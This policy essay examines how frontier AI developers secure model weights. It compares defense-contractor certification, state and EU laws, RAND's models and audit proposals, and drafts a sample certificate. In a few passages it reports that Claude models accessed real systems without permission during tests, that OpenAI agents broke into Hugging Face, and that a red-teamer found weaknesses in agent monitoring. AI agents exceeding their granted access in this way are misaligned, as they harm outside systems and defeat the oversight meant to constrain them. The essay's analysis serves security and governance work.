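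Two outside reviews have found problems in developers' safety work, but neither examined the security of model weights. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to unpublished material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

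Anthropic's employees are another check, and at least 200 of them must receive the complete report. The company set that minimum in July 2026, when it stopped giving the complete report to all staff with ordinary access. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a board member.

### A report that corrected the last one

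Anthropic's August report shows that an honest self-assessment can be very wrong. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for all the outside workers who rate the company's models. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that employed them, exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also disabled logging of what they would have caught.

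Anthropic rated the relevant risk as very low in its February report, which appeared in the middle of that period, and revised the rating in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later searched the messages it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. An executive's approval in February could not have caught the mistake, because the company did not yet know that the filters were off.

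An outside tip exposed a separate problem on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few workers at data-labeling firms had obtained a digital key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was accessible to them for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said nobody had taken weights or reached customers' data.

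Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests over the summer. A mistake in an outside firm's test environment had given them internet access. Thezvi writes that models had unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, examined the OpenAI incident, in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

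None of these cases involved stolen weights, but they give mixed evidence on whether to accept a developer's word that its controls are working. Anthropic published embarrassing faults that no outsider could have discovered from its public documents, though it had missed some of them for months.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The two other leading developers describe their security in more general terms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the security the company expects once a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, including limits on access, monitoring, and regular checks by outside auditors, with a public summary of the findings. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The framework does not require any of them to sign a statement to the government.

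Google DeepMind began using RAND's levels directly when it revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025. It recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field, and DeepMind noted that one company's security achieves much less if others don't take similar measures. A company can recommend a level without claiming to have reached it, so one that recommends SL3 and operates at SL2 hasn't made a false statement about its defenses.

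### What the laws require

Regulation in California, New York and the European Union drew on company frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. The laws mostly require a company to publish a framework and follow it, and they leave much of the content to the company.

| Measure | When it applies | What bears on the security of weights | Who answers for it |
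|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights | The company |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework | The company, under a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits | The company and its auditor |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models | The company, through an authorized representative |
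| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, in law |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Their frameworks must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", so they have to say something about insiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by truthfully stating that it protects its weights from criminals but not from its own engineers.

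The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The fine would have little effect on a developer with billions in revenue, though the developer might care a good deal about the publicity.

Liability of this kind can also encourage vagueness. A careful lawyer would recommend saying "We limit who can reach the weights," which is very hard to prove false, rather than "A second employee approves every request," which becomes false the first time somebody skips the step. Anthropic has so far published specific statements like the second, which puts it at more legal risk than a company that says little.

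SB 53 does not require an officer to sign the framework. California nearly adopted such a rule in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed the statement and described in it how they had verified compliance, and an independent auditor would have checked the company every year. This was the closest equivalent to the SMO's certificate that any American legislature had passed for AI. It was stronger in one respect, because the SMO doesn't have to explain how he or she knows that the certified statements are true.

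Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the veto does not show that he opposed the signature requirement. Anthropic published an analysis of the bill's advantages and drawbacks and later supported SB 53, which requires neither the signature nor the audit.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model fairly closely. Its new oversight office is in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that collects the banks' certificates. The state could ask AI developers for a similar certificate, but the act mainly requires them to publish a framework and report incidents.

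Illinois relies more on outside checks. An auditor under SB 315 could see what a developer had redacted, which neither the public nor California's attorney general can routinely do. The value of the audits will depend on whether auditors test the controls on weights or only read the company's account of them. As introduced in California's 2025–26 session, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies that certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct.

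### Questions from Brussels

The European Union asks the most of AI developers on insider threats. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical equipment that runs them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders among them.

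Anthropic signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from insiders who have access to the weights. These positions are compatible if protection against less privileged employees is enough to satisfy the code, and the European Commission could reasonably ask whether it is.

In August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began, the Commission requested information on security. The procedure for these requests is closer to certification than anything in SB 53. A person with legal authority to represent the company must supply the answers, or a lawyer may do so, but the company stays fully responsible for them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

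The representative answers only when the Commission asks, and need not be a senior executive. But the regulator chooses the questions, so the company can't leave out the awkward ones. By contrast, an SMO certifies the same four statements every year, even if the government wants to know something else.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026).

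The package resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley rules for listed companies, but lacks their duty to publish the results and their criminal penalties for false certification. The technology executives who signed the accord committed to future arrangements, but did not certify the state of their security at the time.

The experience of small listed companies without an auditor suggests that having one could still matter a great deal. An AI auditor would be most useful if it could read the redacted caveats and were free to publish a disagreement, as METR did.

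The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead have developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. The government would learn more about the models than about whether a developer's own staff could steal the weights.

### Developers with classified work

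Some AI developers already handle classified information. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Any classified work under these contracts is subject to the usual NISPOM requirements, but those requirements do not cover the developers' commercial model weights.

It is hard to confirm which frontier developers hold facility clearances, because DCSA doesn't publish a list of cleared companies and the rules forbid a company from using its clearance in advertising. A defense contract is weak evidence of a clearance, since the work may be unclassified or a cleared partner may handle the classified part.

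Anthropic's February report shows how a developer can serve classified customers through a partner. Its Claude Gov models, which it trains to refuse fewer national security requests, ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from government-approved networks. Anthropic wrote that it did not monitor how they used the models. Amazon must hold a clearance to run such a cloud. Anthropic may hold one too, but the arrangement doesn't prove it.

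The most capable Claude Gov model was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the public. A classified network protects the copies stored on it, but the commercial version was hosted in ordinary commercial clouds under ASL-3. That version was trained slightly differently but had much the same abilities. Claude Opus 4.6, which was more capable, was hosted in the same way, so a foreign intelligence service that wanted Anthropic's best weights would have had no reason to attack the classified network.

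## Whether the contractor scheme can be carried over to AI developers

An AI developer's chief executive could easily certify once a year that the company protects its commercial model weights, which the contractors' rules do not cover. But the signature might not mean much without the larger scheme in which a cleared contractor's senior management official (SMO) signs. The contractor must follow detailed rules, can lose its clearance and is eventually inspected.

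### The scheme's seven parts

| Part of the contractor scheme | What AI developers have now | How they could get the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, binding standard | Their own published frameworks | A law or contract that names a list of controls |
| Information the government controls | Only in government work | A law that regulates privately owned weights |
| Clearance the government can withdraw | Only for classified work | A license, or a power to suspend training or sales |
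| Vetted staff | The company's own screening | Government checks on people who can reach weights |
| Duty to report incidents | Partial, under new state laws | A duty to report thefts, attempts and suspect insiders |
| Inspector with a right of entry | None in the United States | A law or contract that also covers cloud companies |
| Penalties for lying | Fines under California and EU law | A certificate addressed to a federal agency |

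The most basic problem is the lack of a standard for the signer to certify against. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compared 126 measures from RAND's earlier work on securing model weights with five existing sets of security standards. Several measures had no explicit standard, including monitoring how people and programs interact with weights, staging attempts to smuggle weights out, and vetting investors. Until standards bodies fill those gaps, a regulator could hold a developer to the developer's own list of controls. Anthropic's published list of ten controls would be a reasonable start if the company had to commit to it in January and report any later change.

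The government normally can't classify commercial model weights, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Congress could still regulate the weights, as it has regulated other dangerous private property. RAND's cases include nuclear plants and high-risk chemical sites, whose owners had to follow federal security rules. But the chemical program rested on a temporary statute that expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it, and an AI scheme with a temporary statute could lapse in the same way.

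A large AI developer that lost its clearance would lose some government contracts but none of its commercial customers. Mitch and colleagues similarly note that a firm that doesn't depend on government business can leave the National Industrial Security Program (NISP) if the rules become too burdensome. A power to suspend training or sales would be a much stronger threat to a developer, but officials would probably hesitate to use so severe a power, just as they hesitate to revoke clearances.

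Vetting raises a different difficulty, because many of the people who build these models are not US citizens. RAND sets out three options:

- full security clearances for researchers in sensitive posts, which only citizens can hold;
- background checks without a clearance, which could cover foreigners but would need new legal authority;
- a pass-or-fail check of names against government databases, like the one that chemical sites once used.

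By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and a standard government background check can take months or years. Vetting can also fail, as it did with Harold Martin, who held clearances while he took classified papers home for nearly two decades.

Contractors must report espionage, lost secrets and adverse information about cleared employees. The state AI laws require incident reports, but they do not require a developer to tell the government that an engineer with access to weights has unexplained money or a worrying foreign contact. RAND suggests a 72-hour limit for reporting serious security incidents, the same limit defense contractors have for cyber incidents, and quarterly reports on lesser ones. The government would also need to share information with developers. One industry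 expert told the RAND team that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend.

The penalties for lying are the easiest part to carry over. The federal false-statement law covers any matter within an agency's jurisdiction, so a developer could be prosecuted without any new criminal law if it deliberately lied in certifying its security to an agency with authority over the subject. The False Claims Act would apply only if the certificate affected a government payment.

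### Fewer developers, busier systems

The small number of AI developers is a great advantage for inspection. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has a field force of 329 for more than 12,500 facilities. If a regulator inspected ten developers four times a year, and each inspection took ten people three weeks, the inspections would take 6,000 working days a year, or about 27 full-time inspectors. An inspector could then read a self-assessment within weeks of its signing, while a cleared contractor's report may wait more than two years.

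Finding 27 suitable people might be harder than paying them, because they would need to understand very large computing systems and developers could offer them far more money. RAND also recommends that government hackers test developers' defenses, but notes that the military's teams have trouble keeping staff and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost some of its testers in 2025.

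The inspectors would also have a harder job than DCSA's. At Alder Street Optics, the invented lens maker, a classified drawing stays in the safe until somebody needs it, and an inspector can count the drawings. An AI developer runs copies of its weights in several data centers, some owned by cloud companies, to serve customers at any hour. Many employees and automated programs work on those systems every day. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so counting files would not reveal the theft.

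Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody can connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers won't use the connection to extract the weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. An inspection of offices and staff records would miss such an attack. The regulator would have to examine access logs and limits on outgoing data, and would need the right to do so at cloud companies too.

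The number of people who need close supervision may be small. Nevo said that most work at AI companies does not require direct read access to the full weights of the best model, and that the strictest precautions would apply to small groups. A developer that limited access to 50 people could vet and monitor them much more thoroughly than it could its whole staff. A certification rule would be useful even before any inspection, because the chief executive would want to answer for fewer people and would therefore have a reason to limit access.

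The certificate should also avoid promising too much. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting model weights, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's second security level or moving into the third. Developing even the option to protect some weights against foreign states could take years, according to *Beyond Corporate Promises* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. An executive asked to certify now that the company could stop state hackers would have to refuse or lie, much like the New York bankers whose first form made no allowance for small breaches. An executive can truthfully certify the controls that the company runs, but testers who try to break in should judge whether those controls would stop a skilled attacker.

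### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues studied how eight American programs get private organizations to follow security rules, then proposed four ways to apply the lessons to AI.

| Model | Closest precedents | Who checks | Security, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Nuclear plants, chemical sites | Government inspectors and test attackers | High |
| Authorization for federal use | FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for agencies | Accredited outside assessors | Medium |
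| Industry certification | Payment cards, the electricity grid | Outside auditors accredited by an industry body | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Groups that share information on threats | Nobody, as a rule | Low |

Under the first approach, Congress would give an office in the Department of Commerce authority over developers of high-risk models. The amount of computing used in training would determine how strict the rules were. Developers under the strictest rules would write security plans to stop foreign states. The office would approve the plans, inspect the companies and arrange test attacks.

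The second model would work through federal purchasing. An outside assessor would test the developer, an agency would authorize its models for government use, and the authorization would lapse after a set period, such as two years. RAND proposed basing this on the 2022 White House memorandum behind the software attestation form, but the Office of Management and Budget withdrew that memorandum in January 2026, so the model would need a new policy. The model is also limited because developers can avoid strict conditions by not selling to the government.

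In the third model, developers could choose whether to join the industry body, but members would have to accept its audits and decisions. The risk is that companies won't fully comply, as some electricity companies didn't with their industry's voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress gave that industry's standards body power to penalize companies that didn't comply. The fourth model leaves companies free to choose their own practices and offers them technical standards, intelligence, test attacks and help with vetting staff.

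The NISP is one of RAND's eight cases, used as an example of detailed rules, protection graded by the harm a leak would do, and a benefit the government can take away. The report also uses it to show how security rules can keep small firms out of government work. The report does not discuss the annual self-inspection or the SMO's certificate, and none of the four models has a named executive sign a statement.

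The first model allows self-certification mainly at its lowest level, for developers that train with less than 10²³ operations, which is less computing than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-3 in 2020. RAND limits it largely to these developers because self-assessment had worked poorly in other programs. The health department at first relied largely on medical providers' own assessments of how they protected patients' records, and found widespread noncompliance when it began to audit a sample. RAND draws the same lesson from defense contractors that attested to their own cybersecurity.

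This is a good argument against relying on a certificate alone, but RAND did not examine whether a certificate adds anything to an inspection. The ratings in the table are also judgments, since Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which approach produces the best security. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time.

### Independent auditors

Others want private auditors to do most of the checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that companies can't solve this by publishing more because many security details should stay secret. An auditor can read those details under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion. The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft.

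The paper has more than 40 listed contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim, and some work for organizations that assess AI systems. It ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they can support. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more confidential material and rely less on the company's claims. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

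A signed certificate would still be useful because, for some years, even a good auditor will have to take some of what a developer says on trust. If the chief executive had to certify the same information to the government, a deliberate lie to the auditor could also be a crime. The auditor could find mistakes that the executive had certified in good faith, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

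The most obvious problem with auditors is that the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also recommend a body to oversee auditors, like the one that has supervised the auditors of listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under that proposal, the government would approve the body's standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

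The White House accord of September 2026 names no agency to supervise the companies. It also does not specify who their outside auditors will be or what they must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, although she runs a firm that sells these assessments and stands to gain from a system of accredited auditors.

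Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they propose that it lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it stop holding. The same rule would improve an annual certificate. For example, a developer that moved its model weights to a new cloud provider in March should have to correct the certificate it signed in January.

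### Treating weights as state secrets

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) comes closest to asking for the contractor scheme itself. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harm that government secrecy does, still thinks the most dangerous models need it. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and subject intermediate ones to safety tests, disclosure rules, and legally enforced secrecy for their weights. For the highest-risk models, he wants data centers that the government audits, cleared staff, insider threat training, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

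If such a system worked like the existing one, a developer would need a facility clearance to hold the weights of its own best models. It would have to inspect itself every year, and its senior management official would have to certify the result. Arnold doesn't mention the certification, but his plan would probably carry it over with the rest of the contractor system.

He argues that companies can't defend themselves against a determined foreign state, and that disclosure rules do nothing to stop spies. He relies partly on a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. That is evidence of weak defenses, though it concerns sabotage rather than theft. The contractors' rules wouldn't necessarily fix those defenses, since DCSA has been doing less than half of the reviews that fall due, and Peter Williams sold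 a cleared defense contractor's hacking tools to a Russian broker for three years.

Arnold summarizes the opposing view that AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their work, because they want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese domination. On this view, heavy rules would slow them down, while export controls hold China back. Some of this is convincing, because no developer wants a rival to get its best model for free. But a developer weighs only its own losses. If a foreign army used stolen weights for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on other people, so a company acting in its own interest would still spend too little on security.

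Others worry that developers would lose staff. Dean Ball, who later contributed to the paper on auditing, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if the government tried to make them live in rural North Dakota. He was talking about a secret national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Self-inspection and certification would not require anyone to move. Vetting might still drive some researchers away, which is another reason to limit it to people with access to the model weights.

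Concern about state power is harder to address. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use the best models are moving from open politics to national security officials. It cites an export control directive as a sign of how much control the government already has over AI companies. A license for weights would increase that control, because an official who could withdraw it over a security fault could also threaten to withdraw it for other reasons. Requiring companies to certify their security and admit inspectors would give the government information about them without the power to close them.

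The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, takes a middle position. It agrees that companies can't stop state hackers alone but recommends government help rather than regulation, in the form of voluntary guidelines, fast warnings about threats and a lead agency for the industry. Developers would probably welcome all three. The weakness is that outsiders wouldn't learn which developers had followed the guidelines.

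For now, federal policy is closest to self-regulation. Five days after the accord, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due 120 days later, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### A draft certificate

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed the contractors' annual certification itself as a model for AI developers, so the draft below is a new combination of existing pieces. It takes the SMO's four statements and adds what they lack.

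Dunmore Systems, an invented developer, has 1,500 employees, 70 of whom can reach the complete weights of its best model. It runs the model in its own data center and in two that belong to cloud companies. Its chief executive and its head of security would sign the following:

1. Between October 4 and 29, 2027, people who do not run our weight security program inspected every system that held or could reach the weights of our three most capable models. They tested those systems against the 40 controls that we filed with the regulator in January.
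2. Every director, every executive who can change the security budget, and our majority owner received the full inspection report on November 8. Both signers have read it.
3. We have corrected the faults in List A. The faults in List B remain open, and for each one the list gives the temporary protection, the person responsible and the repair date.
4. Management approved the security staff and spending in List C, which also shows what the head of security requested and did not get.
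5. List D names every system, account, group of people and outside company that any of the 40 controls did not cover, with dates and reasons.
6. We have given the regulator the full inspection report.
7. *Either:* Apart from the exceptions in List D, we met all 40 controls throughout the year. *Or:* We materially failed to meet the controls in List E.

The first four statements follow the contractors' certificate, with tighter wording. Under the contractors' version, an SMO can certify an inspection done by the person who runs the program, need not have read the report, and can promise "full support" without mentioning money. The added statements address other failures.

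| Addition | Failure that it answers |
|---|---|
| Controls named and filed in January | An SMO certifies no standard, and Anthropic narrowed its own standard in the month it first applied it |
| List of exceptions | Defense contractors file a total score that hides which protections are missing, and Anthropic blacked out its caveats |
| Report given to the regulator | DCSA may not read a contractor's report for more than two years |
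| Admission of noncompliance | Software suppliers that could not attest lost the sale, so honesty cost more than a false answer |

Suppose the inspection at Dunmore finds three problems. For eight weeks in the spring, a test system released weights with one employee's approval instead of two. An engineer who left in June kept a working access token for 19 days, a lapse much like the unchanged safe combination at Alder Street. Twelve employees of one cloud company can reach the servers that run the model, but Dunmore doesn't know whether anyone has vetted them.

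Under the contractors' wording, the chief executive could withdraw the token, fix the test system, decide that the cloud company's staff were someone else's responsibility, and truthfully certify that Dunmore had taken appropriate corrective action. On the draft form, he must put the 12 people in List D and choose between the two versions of the last statement. New York's experience suggests that he would try to call the lapses immaterial. The regulator could prevent that by defining "material" in advance, for example to include any lapse that would have let one person copy a complete set of weights. He would then have to choose the admission because of the test system and probably the token.

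A senior official will admit a fault only if the consequences are milder than those for hiding it. RAND's first model offers a workable scale of penalties. A developer that admitted a fault would get a deadline to repair it, such as 30 days for a critical fault and 90 for a moderate one, and would pay nothing if it met the deadline. A developer that failed to repair a critical fault would owe $10 million and then, for instance, $5 million a day. RAND suggests capping the total at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the fine would reach the $100 million cap after 18 days and stop growing, so the regulator would still need a stronger power, such as the power to suspend work on new models. Hiding a fault should carry a separate penalty outside the cap.

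The full report would be very useful to a thief. If a regulator kept ten of them on an ordinary network, someone who broke in could learn the weaknesses of the whole industry. Dunmore could instead deliver its report on paper to a secure office, or keep it on its own premises and file only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the document that would change if anybody altered a word. In that case, inspectors would read the report at Dunmore within a month and check it against the code.

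The list of exceptions will omit any gap that executives don't know about, however the list is worded. A developer can reduce this problem by testing each control on every system it is supposed to cover, instead of asking the control's owner whether it works. The regulator should do the same with a random sample.

Test attacks would check whether an intruder could get past the certified controls, which the certificate does not cover. CISA once spent eight months simulating a foreign state's attack on a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. A similar exercise at Dunmore might show that all 40 controls worked as certified but an intruder could still reach the weights, in which case the list of controls would need to change.

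Without a new law, the Defense Department could require the certificate in its contracts with AI developers and make payment depend on it. The requirement would have to cover the commercial weights as well as the government's copy. Dunmore could then be sued under the False Claims Act over its invoices, and an engineer who knew that List D was incomplete could bring a whistleblower suit, as employees did against Raytheon and Georgia Tech. If a developer refused to sign, the department would have to decide whether to do without a leading model.
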